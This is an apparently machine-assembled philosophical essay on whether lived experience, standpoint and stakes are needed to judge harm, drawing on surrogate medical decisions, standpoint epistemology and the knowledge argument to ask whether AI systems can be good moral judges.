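# Lived experience, vulnerability and stakes as sources of moral knowledge

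## What the dispute is about

Doctors, judges and members of ethics committees often judge harms they have never suffered. Philosophers disagree about how much that matters. Some hold that judging harms well requires having suffered something, occupying a certain social position, depending on others, or having something to lose. Others hold that the best judge is disinterested, with nothing to gain or lose from the outcome. The disagreement is sharper for AI systems, which have no lived experience (what a person learns by going through something rather than reading or hearing about it) and, on the usual account, nothing to lose.

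Suppose a patient has had a severe stroke and cannot speak, write or signal. Her doctors can offer a treatment that may give her several more years, but it will hurt for weeks and may fail. Three candidates could judge whether she should have it: a man who has had the treatment himself, a doctor who has given it to many people but never had it, and an AI system with access to her medical record and old messages.

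*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) describes two standards in medical ethics for such decisions. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate (whoever decides for the patient) tries to make the choice the patient would have made. Under the best-interest standard, which applies when nobody knows her wishes, the surrogate tries to do what is best for her. The two standards call for different knowledge. The former patient's memory of the pain bears directly on her best interest but is a poor guide to what she would have wanted. It may even get in the way, since human surrogates tend to project their own hopes and fears onto the patient. Ahmad reports that surrogates' accuracy rarely exceeds 68 percent, even among close relatives.

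The AI candidate already exists as a prototype, although Ahmad notes that no such system had yet entered clinical practice. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) built one and asked 15 people, over four workshops, to train it as their personal proxy for advance care planning, in which people settle ahead of time what treatment they would want. They found 86.7 percent agreement with the proxy. This figure can't be fairly compared with the 68 percent, because the group was tiny and its members were there to correct the proxy, which the stroke patient cannot do.

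### Four tasks of a judge

The word "judge" covers four tasks in this case, and a candidate may be good at one and bad at another. The first is to notice the harms, including those not recorded in the chart, such as fear at night or the shame of having strangers wash her. The second is to gauge how bad each harm is. The third is to weigh it against other harms, here mainly the pain against an earlier death. The fourth is to have the authority to decide, so that the hospital acts on the decision and a person answers for it afterwards.

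Authority is the most clearly separate from the rest, since a neighbor with excellent judgment still cannot sign the consent form. But Ahmad warns that people may mistake an algorithm's confidence for ethical authority. Weighing is difficult for its own reasons, which have little to do with anyone's feelings. A mistaken order not to resuscitate can end the life of a patient who wanted to live, whereas doctors and relatives can revisit a mistaken decision to keep treating. Ahmad therefore argues that a fair system should not count the two errors equally.

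The sources of moral knowledge that philosophers defend bear on different tasks. Standpoint theorists, who think that disadvantaged groups can work out a better understanding of society, mostly make claims about noticing. Knowledge by acquaintance, which is knowing what something is like from having experienced it, matters mainly for gauging. The ideal observer, an imagined judge who is fully informed and impartial, is mainly a model for weighing. An argument can therefore succeed for one task and have no force for another, and much of the writing on AI and moral judgment leaves the task unspecified.

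### Testimony and deference

Nobody has experienced everything, so every judge learns partly from testimony, meaning what other people say or write. The doctor in the example has never had the treatment but has listened to many people who have. Among other things, the two camps disagree about whether those people's reports can convey how bad the pain was, or only that it was very bad.

Deferring to someone means adopting their judgment as one's own because they are better placed to judge. This goes further than believing what they say. The doctor could believe all of the former patient's account and still reject his view that nobody should go through it.

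Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, compares two policies for deferring to AI systems that are more reliable than their users in some domain. Under preemptionism, the system's output replaces the user's own reasons. The argument for this is that if the system is right more often, mixing in one's own weaker reasons only lowers the odds of a correct answer. Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, on which the output is a weighty reason to add to the others, partly because users may wrongly assume the system has already taken their reasons into account, and partly because an opaque system gives no sign of doubt when it is going wrong. Lange thinks users should hold back from deferring when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, when the system shows bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when they know something the system plausibly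 did not take into account. A daughter who remembers what the patient once remarked at a friend's deathbed has knowledge of this last kind.

The track-record argument has a further weakness when applied to judgments of harm. A pathologist can check an AI system's reading of a scan against a tissue sample. There is no comparable check for how bad six weeks of pain are, so nobody can count how often the system got it right. Substituted judgment is easier to score, because researchers can ask people who can still answer the question themselves.

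### What a language model is and what it lacks

Today the AI system in the example would most likely be a language model. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of human text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Human raters then score its answers, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the developers use the second model to train the first to give answers that people prefer. The training text contains more testimony about illness than any doctor will hear in a career, but a language model has no living body, had no childhood and will not die. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) identifies death, time and care as the conditions that define embodiment.

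The implications for moral judgment are less clear. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, denies that current models reason morally, arguing that they predict tokens and cannot derive for themselves the principles they should follow. That seems too quick, since "predicting the next token" describes a model's output and leaves open how the model produces it. Lu does not try to settle whether full moral agency needs consciousness or a body. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more modest point that good answers in morally charged cases do not show that a model has the understanding or concern that would normally ground them in a person. This is fair, but the stroke patient needs a sound judgment, and missing understanding matters to her mainly if it makes the answers go wrong in cases unlike those in the training text.

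### Necessary or merely helpful

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that some experience is necessary for judging harm well and that closer experience helps. One must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it, but one need not have felt every kind. A person who has never given birth can feel for a woman in labor and want to relieve her pain. Closer experience usually narrows the gap in empathy, but a general sense of pleasure and pain is enough. The doctor and the former patient both meet this requirement, and the former patient has an advantage, but the AI system does not meet it.

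The two claims also need different evidence. One good judge who lacks the experience is enough to refute a claim of necessity. A claim of advantage describes a tendency, so testing it requires comparing many judges. Other strengths may outweigh the advantage in any given case. The former patient might know the most about the pain and still be the worst judge if he assumes that she would bear it as he did. Lacking the advantage counts against a candidate but does not disqualify them.

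The same gap appears in the debate over whether general intelligence requires a body. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) finds convergent evidence that bodily experience grounds human concepts, but holds that the evidence does not support the stronger claim that a system without a body cannot reach general intelligence. Similar caution seems right for harm. People learn what pain is by feeling it, but this does not show that feeling it is the only way to learn enough about it to judge harm.

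### The two arguments

With these distinctions in hand, the opposed positions on AI fit into a few lines each. Call the first the disqualification argument:

1. Judging harm well requires X.
2. An AI system lacks X.
3. So an AI system is unfit to judge harm.

Writers differ on what X is. Véliz says it is sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Stewart (2025), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, says it is a central nervous system. Stewart argues that we know murder is wrong because we can feel what pain and loss are, and that this feeling keeps our ethics tied to the consequences of what we do. AI systems, Stewart writes, have "no skin in the game". Such a system might act lovingly because it had calculated that this served its goals, and would stop as soon as the calculation came out differently.

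Premise 1 is the more heavily contested. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) rejects it where X is felt experience. Semler argues that a being that feels nothing could still have each of the capacities that moral agency seems to require: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. People hold most of their beliefs without any accompanying sensation, and having the concept of equality does not seem to require one either. Semler grants that other concepts are more closely tied to feeling. The concept of pain is surely one of these, and a judge of harm can hardly do without it. The argument is also about what could exist in principle, and Semler does not claim that present systems have moral concepts.

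Premise 1 has a second problem if it rests on Véliz, who concludes that algorithms are not moral agents because they cannot act for moral reasons or answer for what they do. Something could lack both abilities and still give sound verdicts, much as a thermometer gives a sound reading of a fever. Véliz connects agency to sound verdicts by arguing that algorithms only ever pursue proxies for moral goals. A program instructed never to make people cry would leave children unvaccinated until someone wrote in an exception, and it would always need another exception. That example fits hand-written rules better than it fits a language model, whose training text is full of parents taking crying children to be vaccinated. Véliz's point about answerability holds up better, since punishing a robot would be only for show and blaming one lets the people who built it escape responsibility. But that point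 bears on an algorithm's authority rather than on whether its verdicts are sound.

Premise 2 is safer for now. Véliz admits that nobody can prove algorithms feel nothing, but puts the burden of proof on those who think they feel something. How long the premise stays true depends on what X is. Stewart maintains that a nervous system has to grow and can't be manufactured or simulated, which would make the lack of X permanent. If X is having something to lose, engineers might supply it. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* explores how to build constraints modeled on mortality into reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward.

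The impartiality argument runs the other way:

1. Having an interest in the outcome distorts judgment.
2. An AI system has no interest in the outcome.
3. So an AI system judges better than people do.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, come closest to this argument. They call humans "suboptimal" moral judges because, for example, fear of an outcome makes it seem likelier than it is, and racist intuitions skew the judgments of committed egalitarians. They also note that outbreaks of plague in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which sicken and kill more people, did not. They propose disinterested, dispassionate and consistent software, modelled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer. To the objection that morality needs emotion, they reply that emotions matter for the functions they perform, such as flagging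 a possible wrong, and that software could perform these functions with less bias. Their proposal is more modest than the argument above, because the software would apply the user's own principles, within some basic moral limits, and the user could ignore its advice.

One reply to premise 1 of the impartiality argument is that people with an interest in a matter often look harder at it and know more about it. Premise 2 is also contested. Lange notes that AI systems work without the social and economic pressures on human experts, but the companies that train and sell them face such pressures. A disinterested system may also be biased. Ahmad points out that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalized patients, so a system that learns from those records can be wrong about these patients even when it has nothing to gain. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows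 only with the further premise that the system is at least as good as people in every other respect, which defenders of the disqualification argument deny.

The two arguments conflict less directly than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of stakes. The impartiality argument is an objection to stakes in the particular decision, such as an inheritance that depends on whether the patient lives. The disqualification argument requires stakes in life generally, namely a body that can be hurt and a death to come. The doctor in the example can have stakes in life without having any in the decision. On the usual account, an AI system has neither, so one could think it well placed to weigh harms fairly but poor at judging how serious they are.

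More than a billion people now use such systems. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's own total at 1.2 billion a week. In November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, while Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke up for human control. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favored surrendering free will, and that he distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car. Axios, which published Mills's report, told Castro that it stood by it. Amodei's stated reason for opposing such a surrender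 was that society should never give up legitimacy for efficiency, which is a claim about authority and would hold even if the machines judged better.

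## Standpoint epistemology

Social position is one thing that a judge of harm might need and an AI system might lack. Standpoint epistemologists study how it affects what people know. In *That's Above My Paygrade*, Tilton (2024) observes that anyone who wants to know whether a philosophy department is sexist will probably get a more accurate answer from a woman who works there than from a man. Few people would dispute this, but there is disagreement about why it is so, how far it extends, and whether the man could come to know what she knows.

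### From the factory to the household

Hegel thought that the relation between master and slave is easier to understand from the slave's side. Marx, Engels and the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács applied this idea to class. They held that workers are better placed than capitalists to know that capitalists exploit workers, and how, according to Tilton and Toole's summary in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*.

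Feminists later noticed that Marxists had left out the cooking, cleaning, childbearing and care that make paid work possible. Hartsock built on this division of labor in *The Feminist Standpoint* (2020), a reprint of a 1983 essay. She argued that women could see more easily than men that the social order is not natural, because women were punished when they stepped out of their role. Men could accept that the order was natural, since it worked in their favor.

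The sociologist Dorothy Smith, whose work Harding (1993) discusses in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, argued that men in the ruling groups can spend their days among abstract concepts because women look after everyone's bodies and the places where they live. The better women do this, the less it looks like work, and men come to regard it as part of nature, as sociobiologists did when they called altruism natural in females. A sociologist who starts from women's daily lives will ask who assigned them these tasks and what consequences this has for the economy and the state.

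Three theses came out of this history, and theorists hold them in different combinations. According to the situated knowledge thesis, social position shapes and limits what a person knows. According to the epistemic privilege thesis, positions of disadvantage can give better knowledge of some matters. According to the achievement thesis, people have to work to gain a standpoint, usually together, and do not get one just by belonging to a disadvantaged group. A standpoint here is a critical understanding of society worked out from that group's position. Tilton uses "perspective" for what a person has simply by being situated somewhere. The woman in the philosophy department has a perspective from her first day, but she gains a standpoint only once she has worked out how the department's habits fit a wider pattern.

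Standpoint theorists widely reject a fourth claim that critics often attack, that oppressed people automatically know better. They reject it because some oppressed people sincerely believe the ideas that keep them down. Dror (2021) argues in *Oppression, False Consciousness, and Emancipation* that ideology can distort oppressed people's view of their own situation even where they also have advantages in understanding it. There is less agreement about what standpoint theory is. Alison Wylie's *Why Standpoint Matters* records a dispute over whether it is a theory of knowledge at all or a method for social research that begins from insiders' point of view.

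### The outsider within

In 1940 almost 60 percent of employed Black women in the United States were domestic workers. Collins (1986), in *Learning from the Outsider Within*, argued that they saw white society from an angle that neither their employers nor their own husbands had. They cooked, cleaned, raised the employers' children and advised the employers, so they could see up close that the family owed its position largely to the advantages of racism and not to talent. They also knew they would never belong to that family, and they went home to a different life. The job required them to understand their employers' world as well as their own, so they could compare the two. Collins quotes the writer bell hooks, who grew up on the edge of a small Kentucky town and looked "both from the outside and in from the inside out".

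Servants could learn about their employers partly because they worked close to them and partly because employers treated them as if they did not count. The sociologist Judith Rollins worked as a domestic for six months as part of her research. One day, while she ate lunch in the kitchen, her employers held a conversation there as though the room were empty. She took out a pad and wrote field notes for ten minutes, and they gave no sign of noticing.

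Employers had no comparable view of their servants, who had good reason to hide what they thought. Tilton cites the line "Got one mind for white folks to see" from a Black American folk poem. The friendliness an employer remembers from years of talking with a maid may have been feigned.

Sometimes the advantage is that a person thinks of an explanation others miss. Cotton (2026), in *Digital Dirty Laundry*, retells an example from the philosopher Briana Toole. Jack and Jane, teaching assistants on a logic course, wonder why so few women enroll. Both know the stereotype that women find logic dull, and both have heard rumors that the lecturer behaves improperly toward female students. Jack concludes that women are not interested. Jane, who has had to think about such lecturers when choosing courses, suspects that women are avoiding this lecturer. Jack could understand her explanation if she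 gave it to him, but he does not think of it himself.

These cases are far more relevant to noticing harms than to weighing them. Someone can also see an employer's secrets without having a correct account of racism. Collins allows that the outlines of a Black women's standpoint may be unclear to Black women themselves, and she gives Black women intellectuals the task of clarifying it.

### Strong objectivity and the view from nowhere

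Scientists commonly treat bias as a failure of neutrality and prescribe more careful method, a remedy Harding thinks is too weak. When several laboratories repeat an experiment, differences in the results tend to reveal values on which the researchers differ, but not values they all share. If a profession excludes all women and all African Americans, no amount of replication among its members is likely to expose an assumption that suits them all. Method in the usual sense also begins only after somebody has chosen the problem and the concepts.

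Harding's alternative is "strong objectivity". She argues that researchers should study themselves and their community as causes of their own beliefs, just as they study their subject matter. They should also take their first questions from the lives of people whom the community has pushed aside, because those people are less likely to take its assumptions for granted. The answers may lie elsewhere, for instance in the conduct of the officials who set policy. Anyone can use the method, and Harding points out that Hegel analyzed the relationship between master and slave from the slave's position without being a slave himself.

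Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, criticized the ideal of an observer who sees from no particular position. She complained that women and other outsiders "are not allowed not to have a body", so their limited point of view counts as a disqualifying bias, while scientists who claim to have no point of view escape the charge. Haraway called this pretense "the god trick" and argued for "the view from a body". Her target is close to the ideal observer whom Giubilini and Savulescu want software to imitate. On her account, a judge who claims to have no standpoint still has one but does not disclose it.

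The obvious worry is relativism. If every belief is shaped by its origin, so is the belief that marginalized people's lives are a good place to start inquiry. Harding accepts this and expects better theories to replace standpoint theory one day, but she denies that all positions are therefore equal. The claim that women's uteruses wander around their bodies when they study mathematics is either true or false, she argues, and people who started from women's lives were better at rejecting claims of that sort. Her reply is sensible, but it makes the superiority of marginal starting points an empirical question that has to be settled field by field.

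### Essentialism, difference and the dilemma

Critics accused Hartsock of essentialism for describing a standpoint available to women. If women as a group know something that men do not, it seems that all women must share some feature that produces the knowledge. Tilton and Toole reply that most standpoint theorists appealed to what society does to women, which could have been different, and never to biology.

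That answer leads to a harder objection, because society does not treat all women the same way. Collins developed a Black feminist standpoint partly because white theorists had generalized from themselves. But Black women differ in class, sexuality and disability, and if each difference creates a separate standpoint, eventually each person has a private one that nobody else can criticize. The usual reply is the achievement thesis, which says that people build a feminist standpoint, as opposed to a women's standpoint, by comparing many different lives. The theory can then draw on the differences among women.

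However, if the knowledge comes from the work, perhaps anyone can do the work, and social position stops mattering. The philosopher Sharon Crasnow avoids this result by holding that only marginalized people can achieve the standpoint, and only if they put in the work.

Tilton thinks this repair is a mistake, because it leads to what Tilton calls the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis:

1. Only people in a marginalized position can achieve the corresponding standpoint.
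2. People without the standpoint face strong limits on what they can know about important matters.
3. So socially dominant people face such limits, and cannot escape them.

Tilton cites the philosopher Kate Manne as someone who accepts the conclusion. Manne limited a book on misogyny mainly to the situation of straight white women because she thought she would inevitably make a mess of anything further from her own position.

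Tilton rejects premise 1, and the best evidence against it comes from two books. In 1975 Susan Brownmiller, a white feminist, published an influential study of rape that relied on the myth of the Black rapist, as Angela Davis later showed. Brownmiller's race did not make this error inevitable, since Gerda Lerner, also white, had criticized the same myth in 1972 and explained how it served to excuse the abuse of Black women. Tilton also argues that the thesis is politically harmful because it gives comfortable people an excuse for staying ignorant. That may be true, but a harmful thesis can still be correct, so Lerner's example is the stronger objection.

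Tilton escapes the dilemma by specifying what marginalization contributes. Marginalized people get evidence, because others push them into roles that fit badly and the pushing becomes visible. They experience friction between the stereotypes about them and what they know of themselves. They also have an incentive to find out how the arrangement works, since it works against them. People need these advantages to create a standpoint, but others can learn it afterwards. Lerner's text fits this account, since she wrote that Black women had perceived the connection very clearly and early. Her case shows that an outsider can learn such a thing, but not that an outsider would have found it first.

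### Deference or inclusion

If dominant people could not know about oppression, it would be sensible for them to take the word of those who can. Some philosophers recommend roughly this. Tilton and Toole discuss a case from Pearlman and Williams in which a nonbinary person tells someone who isn't nonbinary that marking all-gender bathrooms with mermaids and aliens is harmful. Pearlman and Williams hold that the listener should accept this even if the speaker gives no reasons.

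Tilton and Toole distinguish two kinds of deference. Most people defer to climate scientists because they lack the time to learn the science, though in principle they could. "Pure" deference is appropriate only when the listener could not learn the truth even in principle. If people like Lerner can learn about oppression that they do not suffer, pure deference is not appropriate here. A listener who just defers about bathroom signs has the right opinion but cannot defend it, and will probably miss the same dismissive attitude when it turns up in another form. Listeners who make a habit of deferring also leave all the work of getting things right to people who already have too much to do.

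Tilton and Toole argue for inclusion, in which listeners give special weight to what marginalized people say about their situation and, when a claim surprises them, find out why the speaker believes it. This resembles Lange's advice about AI systems, which is to treat an expert's verdict as a weighty reason and keep thinking. Tilton and Toole do not say how much weight is enough, and their objection is strongest against habitual deference. A doctor who has to decide quickly may do best to defer. Their example of inclusion is Grandfathers for Yes, a group of older men who campaigned to end Ireland's constitutional ban on abortion. The example is evidence that unexpected allies persuade voters, but it isn't evidence about who understood the issue.

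In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Táíwò raises a separate objection, that people who defer to whoever is present may be deferring to someone without the experience in question. A journalist who was not Black once offered Táíwò, a Black philosophy professor, a story she had been preparing, because she had no idea what being Black was like. Táíwò points out that getting into a newsroom or a conference room is itself an advantage, which people often owe to earlier advantages. The people most affected by injustice are disproportionately likely to be in prison, far from any such room. This objection applies even if experience does give unique knowledge. One remedy is to seek out evidence from oppressed people. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, named for a Greek word for inquiry, argues for doing so and leaves open whether moral reasons could justify something closer to full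 deference.

### Whether oppression itself gives an advantage

*Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (Vanello, 2025) reports Lidal Dror's view that being oppressed mostly does not give people moral knowledge that others cannot gain. Dror holds that oppression is wrong largely because of objective features, such as unequal treatment or restricted freedom, which anyone can in principle learn to spot, explain and recognize in new settings. Oppressed people tend to be better at this because they have more of the relevant experiences and more motivation. The one advantage Dror thinks others cannot share is knowing whether a particular experience hurts. Even there, Dror thinks what matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, rather than exactly what the hurt feels like.

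Vanello grants that outsiders can acquire every ability on Dror's list but thinks the list is too short. Vanello argues that sexual harassment is wrong partly because the victim must afterwards go through the painful process of rebuilding a sense of self as someone to whom this happened, and that only people who have gone through this process can draw a general understanding of the wrong from it. As an example, Vanello says that nobody would replace a Holocaust survivor's testimony with a historian's account, however learned.

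The illustration is weaker than it looks, since people may value survivors' testimony partly out of respect. Still, Vanello identifies something that Dror's list omits, the pain of rebuilding a self. This pain bears on how bad wrongs are, while Dror is concerned mainly with detecting and explaining them. Vanello also thinks that outsiders can draw new reasons from survivors' descriptions and use them to train their moral perception, so even this privileged understanding is partly teachable. In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, Walter and Mossner (2026) ask a related question, whether oppressed people have an advantage in feeling as well as in knowledge.

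### Does an AI system have a standpoint?

If the strong disadvantage thesis were true, it would supply the first premise of the disqualification argument, at least for harms that come from oppression. Without that thesis, an AI system's lack of a disadvantaged position is a handicap of unknown size. The size depends on whether the system has no standpoint, has absorbed the outlook of dominant groups, or could achieve a standpoint as Lerner did.

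Cotton argues that chatbots have no standpoint. They resemble the outsider within, such as a servant in a family's home, in that people think they are of no social consequence and tell them things they would hide from one another. Developers also train models on unguarded writing from the web. But a servant can see that the family excludes her, work out why, and resist. Cotton holds that a chatbot cannot experience exclusion or reflect on its role, and that, like a microscope, it is not wronged by being restricted. The epistemic advantage therefore goes to the companies that store the conversations.

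The point about companies is convincing, because only they can search those records at scale. Cotton denies that chatbots reflect, on the grounds that they match statistical patterns. That argument is open to the same objection as Lu's denial of moral reasoning. The claim about exclusion is easier to defend. If a chatbot has nothing at stake and cannot chafe at a role, it lacks the friction and incentive that Tilton describes, and so has no marginalized perspective of its own.

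Harding says that all knowledge claims "bear the fingerprints of the communities that produce them", and developers build language models from such claims. Anyone who calls a model impartial because it belongs to no group is therefore repeating the god trick.

Several writers argue that language models acquire a slant from their training text and their developers. *A database to support the evaluation of gender biases in GPT-4o output* (2025) draws on standpoint theory and says that language models have "a particular perspective on the world". Ramsoomair (2025), in *Pressing Matters*, argues that biased training data narrows the range of views in circulation and reduces "epistemic friction", the clash of views that leads people to question prevailing ones. *Large Language Models as Political Actors* traces models' political bias to values embedded in them and treats it as more than a technical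 flaw.

According to the achievement thesis, nobody inherits a standpoint, so a model acquires only a perspective in this way. That perspective may not be the dominant one, because training text includes plenty of writing by people with little power, and developers can change a model's outlook after training on that text. Harding was writing about laboratories, but her argument suggests that a dominant slant would be hardest to find when everyone who rates the model's answers shares it. Developers can see disagreements between raters in the scores, but when all the raters share an assumption, the model learns it and nothing in the scores draws attention to it. Strong objectivity would then require raters from outside the usual pool and some scrutiny of the developers.

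Tilton's theory is about people, but one can infer from it that an AI system could achieve a standpoint. Tilton holds that outsiders achieve one by degrees, through work such as reading what marginalized people write about oppression, talking with them, questioning stereotypes, and reflecting on how dominant ideas shape thought. A language model's training covers much of the reading, and the model can converse with anyone who has access to it. Its lack of social experience may also be less of a disadvantage than one would expect, because Tilton thinks dominant people get little help from reflecting on their own experience and must start from other people's.

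AI systems are weaker at learning from conversation, which helps outsiders because real people can correct a mistaken picture of them. Cotton notes that commercial models do not learn from their users in real time, so a correction may last only as long as the chat unless the company uses the conversation to train a later model. Harding makes a harder demand, that members of dominant groups put their bodies on the line for other people's causes until those causes feel like their own. An AI system cannot do this, but Harding presents it as part of becoming fit to work with marginalized people, which seems to be as much about trust and commitment as about knowledge.

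A fluent language model could also appear to have a standpoint when it has none. The philosopher Mariana Ortega, whom Tilton discusses, describes white feminists who cite women of color, profess love for them and still misunderstand them. A model can produce the same citations and warm tone. Tilton and Toole's complaint about deference suggests a better test. Someone who has merely adopted the right opinion about the bathroom signs will miss the same attitude in an unfamiliar setting. Researchers could check whether a model recognizes the attitude there, without the usual vocabulary. A model that passed could notice at least some harms that it has never suffered.

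Even then it would be in Lerner's position, learning from people who had seen the problem first. It would do worst on harms that victims have not yet described in public. Private conversations might reveal some of these. Cotton imagines chatbots before gay rights, receiving questions about same-sex attraction from people who could not safely ask anyone else. The companies running them could have learned how common same-sex attraction was long before the public did.

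## Knowing suffering by undergoing it

Dror holds that outsiders can learn most of what oppressed people know about oppression, but makes an exception for knowing whether a particular experience hurts. This exception may be larger than it looks, because how bad a harm is often depends on how much it hurts. If only people who have suffered can tell how much something hurts, no amount of reading would enable a judge who has never suffered to assess such harms.

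### Mary and the burned hand

The best-known argument that experience teaches something books cannot comes from a 1982 paper by the philosopher Frank Jackson. *The Knowledge Argument* (Gertler, 2005) treats that paper as the argument's definitive statement. Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who grows up in a black-and-white room and learns every physical fact about color vision from black-and-white books and television. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical.

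In *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, Mørch adapts the story to pain. In this version, Mary has never felt pain, either because her room is perfectly safe and she has never been ill, or because she was born with congenital insensitivity to pain, a condition in which people cannot feel bodily pain. She knows everything about nerves and tissue damage. She finds a cure, takes it, and one day burns her hand.

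Mary now at least knows what pain is like. Kahane (2009), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, argues that she also gains normative knowledge. She knew before the accident that people call pain bad and tell each other not to inflict it, and on Kahane's view she now knows why they are right. If so, a judge who has never felt pain lacks some moral knowledge as well as some knowledge of psychology.

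Mørch thinks Mary also learns why people try to avoid pain. Before the accident, she knew only that they do, as a bare regularity, like a law of physics that simply holds. Afterwards, she doesn't need to ask why anyone would avoid something that feels like that. Mørch adds a second character, Maya, who knows some of the physiology of pain, though much less than Mary, and doesn't know that people try to avoid it. When Maya steps on a nail, she can predict at once that she and anyone else who has this feeling will try to avoid it unless they have some reason to put up with it. She can do this after a single experience, whereas scientists usually need many observations to establish a regularity.

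### A fact or an ability

In *What Experience Teaches*, Lewis (1988) denied that Mary learns a fact. He held that knowing what an experience is like is an ability to remember, imagine and recognize it. Mørch quotes a passage in which Lewis adds an ability to predict one's own behavior by imagining a situation. For example, someone who knows the taste of Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, can easily tell whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis was defending physicalism, the view that the physical facts are all the facts. If Mary gains only abilities, her story does not count against physicalism.

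If Jackson is right, a moral judge who has never felt pain is missing a fact about every painful case, and no written description can supply it. The judge could learn every fact from the case file if Lewis is right, and would lack only a skill. Lacking a skill can still be serious, since a person could know every fact about swimming and still drown. But some skills have substitutes, such as a map for people who can't picture a route.

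The skills on Lewis's list also mostly concern one's own experience. A person can imagine the ice cream to learn what they would do themselves. To predict what the stroke patient would put up with, her doctor would also have to know how alike the two of them are. Human surrogates often get this wrong by projecting. A Mary who had never felt pain but had followed thousands of patients might predict better.

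Mørch objects that an ability to predict would not account for everything Mary gains. Evolution might have given people an ability to anticipate the effects of pain, much as infants seem to expect that objects cannot act on one another at a distance. But this ability would not give them any understanding of why their predictions were right. I think this is a good objection to Lewis, though it concerns Mary's understanding more than the accuracy of her predictions.

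 Someone who lacks that understanding could forecast how people will react to pain without seeing why it matters so much to them.

### Whether the feeling reveals the badness

Kahane's claim requires that Mary learn how pain feels and be able to tell from the feeling that it is bad. Many philosophers would object that no description of how things are, including how they feel, settles what is good or bad.

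Lee, in *Metaethical Experientialism*, thinks experiences are an exception. Lee invites doubters to heat a skillet for three minutes, press a hand against it, and ask whether anyone who knows what that is like is in a position to know that it is bad. This challenge is not much of an argument, as Lee nearly admits, but Lee also offers one. Philosophers have described perfectly rational people with appalling values, such as someone who believes that killing for fun is permissible. But Lee knows of nobody who has defended the possibility of a perfectly rational person whose pain hurts as much as anyone's and who concludes from how it feels that pain is good. Such a person seems confused in a way that someone who approves of killing for fun does not. Lee's explanation is that the feeling itself justifies the belief that pain is bad.

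A rival view is that pain is bad because people dislike it. A judge could then learn how bad a pain is from how much the person dislikes it, without knowing how it feels. Lee replies that this view conflicts with Lee's own only if hurting and being disliked are independent. If people dislike pain because it hurts, or if it hurts because they dislike it, the feeling still explains the badness. Anyone who thinks the two are independent must accept the implausible claim that a person could have exactly the experience of someone under torture, not dislike it, and be none the worse for it. Even if Lee is right about what makes pain bad, a judge could still use dislike as evidence of how bad it is.

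The Philosophers' Magazine's *When Pain Isn't Painful* describes people with pain asymbolia, who say that they feel pain when someone pinches or pricks them but that it does not "bother" them. They do not wince or pull away. They had normal pains before their strokes, so they appear to know what "pain" means. Mørch follows the philosopher Nikola Grahek in concluding that ordinary pain combines a sensation with a separate feeling of unpleasantness, and that these patients have only the sensation. Duval and Klein (2025) disagree with critics who say that such a state cannot be pain if pain essentially has both parts. Whether or not the sensation alone counts as pain, a person who had only ever felt that sensation would have learned nothing about why pain is bad, so if a judge needs any experience of pain, it is the experience of its unpleasantness.

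Lee's main claim is that knowing how pain feels is enough to know that it is bad. Even if Lee is right, disqualifying a judge who has never felt pain would require showing that there is no other way to know this. Lee comes close to saying so, arguing that someone who understood only what pain does, and not how it feels, could not work out by reflection that it is bad. But people learn many things from others that they could not have worked out for themselves.

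### Paul on experiences that change people

Paul (2015) argues for a stronger conclusion, that people cannot rationally assign a value to some experiences before living through them. The main example is having a child. In a talk, *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines that your friends have become vampires. They tell you that it is fabulous, but when you ask for details they say that no mere human can understand. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people what something is like and they could not have known this beforehand.

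Paul's argument targets decision theory, in which people multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. A person who has never been a parent does not know what being one is like. Paul infers that this person cannot assign it a value, and so cannot do the calculation. The experience may also change what the person wants. In a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience*, Paul calls the problem "doubly serious" because the values people would assign afterwards may differ radically from those they would assign now.

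Paul writes about choices in one's own life. Applied to someone who judges other people's harms, the reasoning would go like this:

1. How bad an experience is depends on how it feels.
2. A judge who has never had the experience does not know how it feels.
3. So the judge cannot know how bad it is.

The conclusion does not follow, even if both premises are true. The strength of a steel beam depends on its crystal structure, but an engineer who knows nothing about crystals can measure the strength by loading the beam until it bends. The argument also needs the premise that knowing the feeling is the only way to find out how bad the experience is.

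Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that this addition is false. People who have never been through a long labor, or spent a year in isolation in a maximum-security prison, don't know what these experiences are like but know that they are bad. Nobody needs to have been tortured to turn down an offer of torture plus a couple of dollars. Dougherty and colleagues also imagine a "Mystery Closet" at a funfair, where customers have an experience that almost none of them has had before. Thousands have tried it, and all of them valued it greatly. A newcomer has no idea what happens in the closet but has excellent evidence that it is worth entering. When reports conflict, a newcomer can divide their confidence between the possible outcomes. If half of the people who eat durian, a strong-smelling fruit, like it and half find it slightly nauseating, a first-time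 eater should consider both reactions equally likely.

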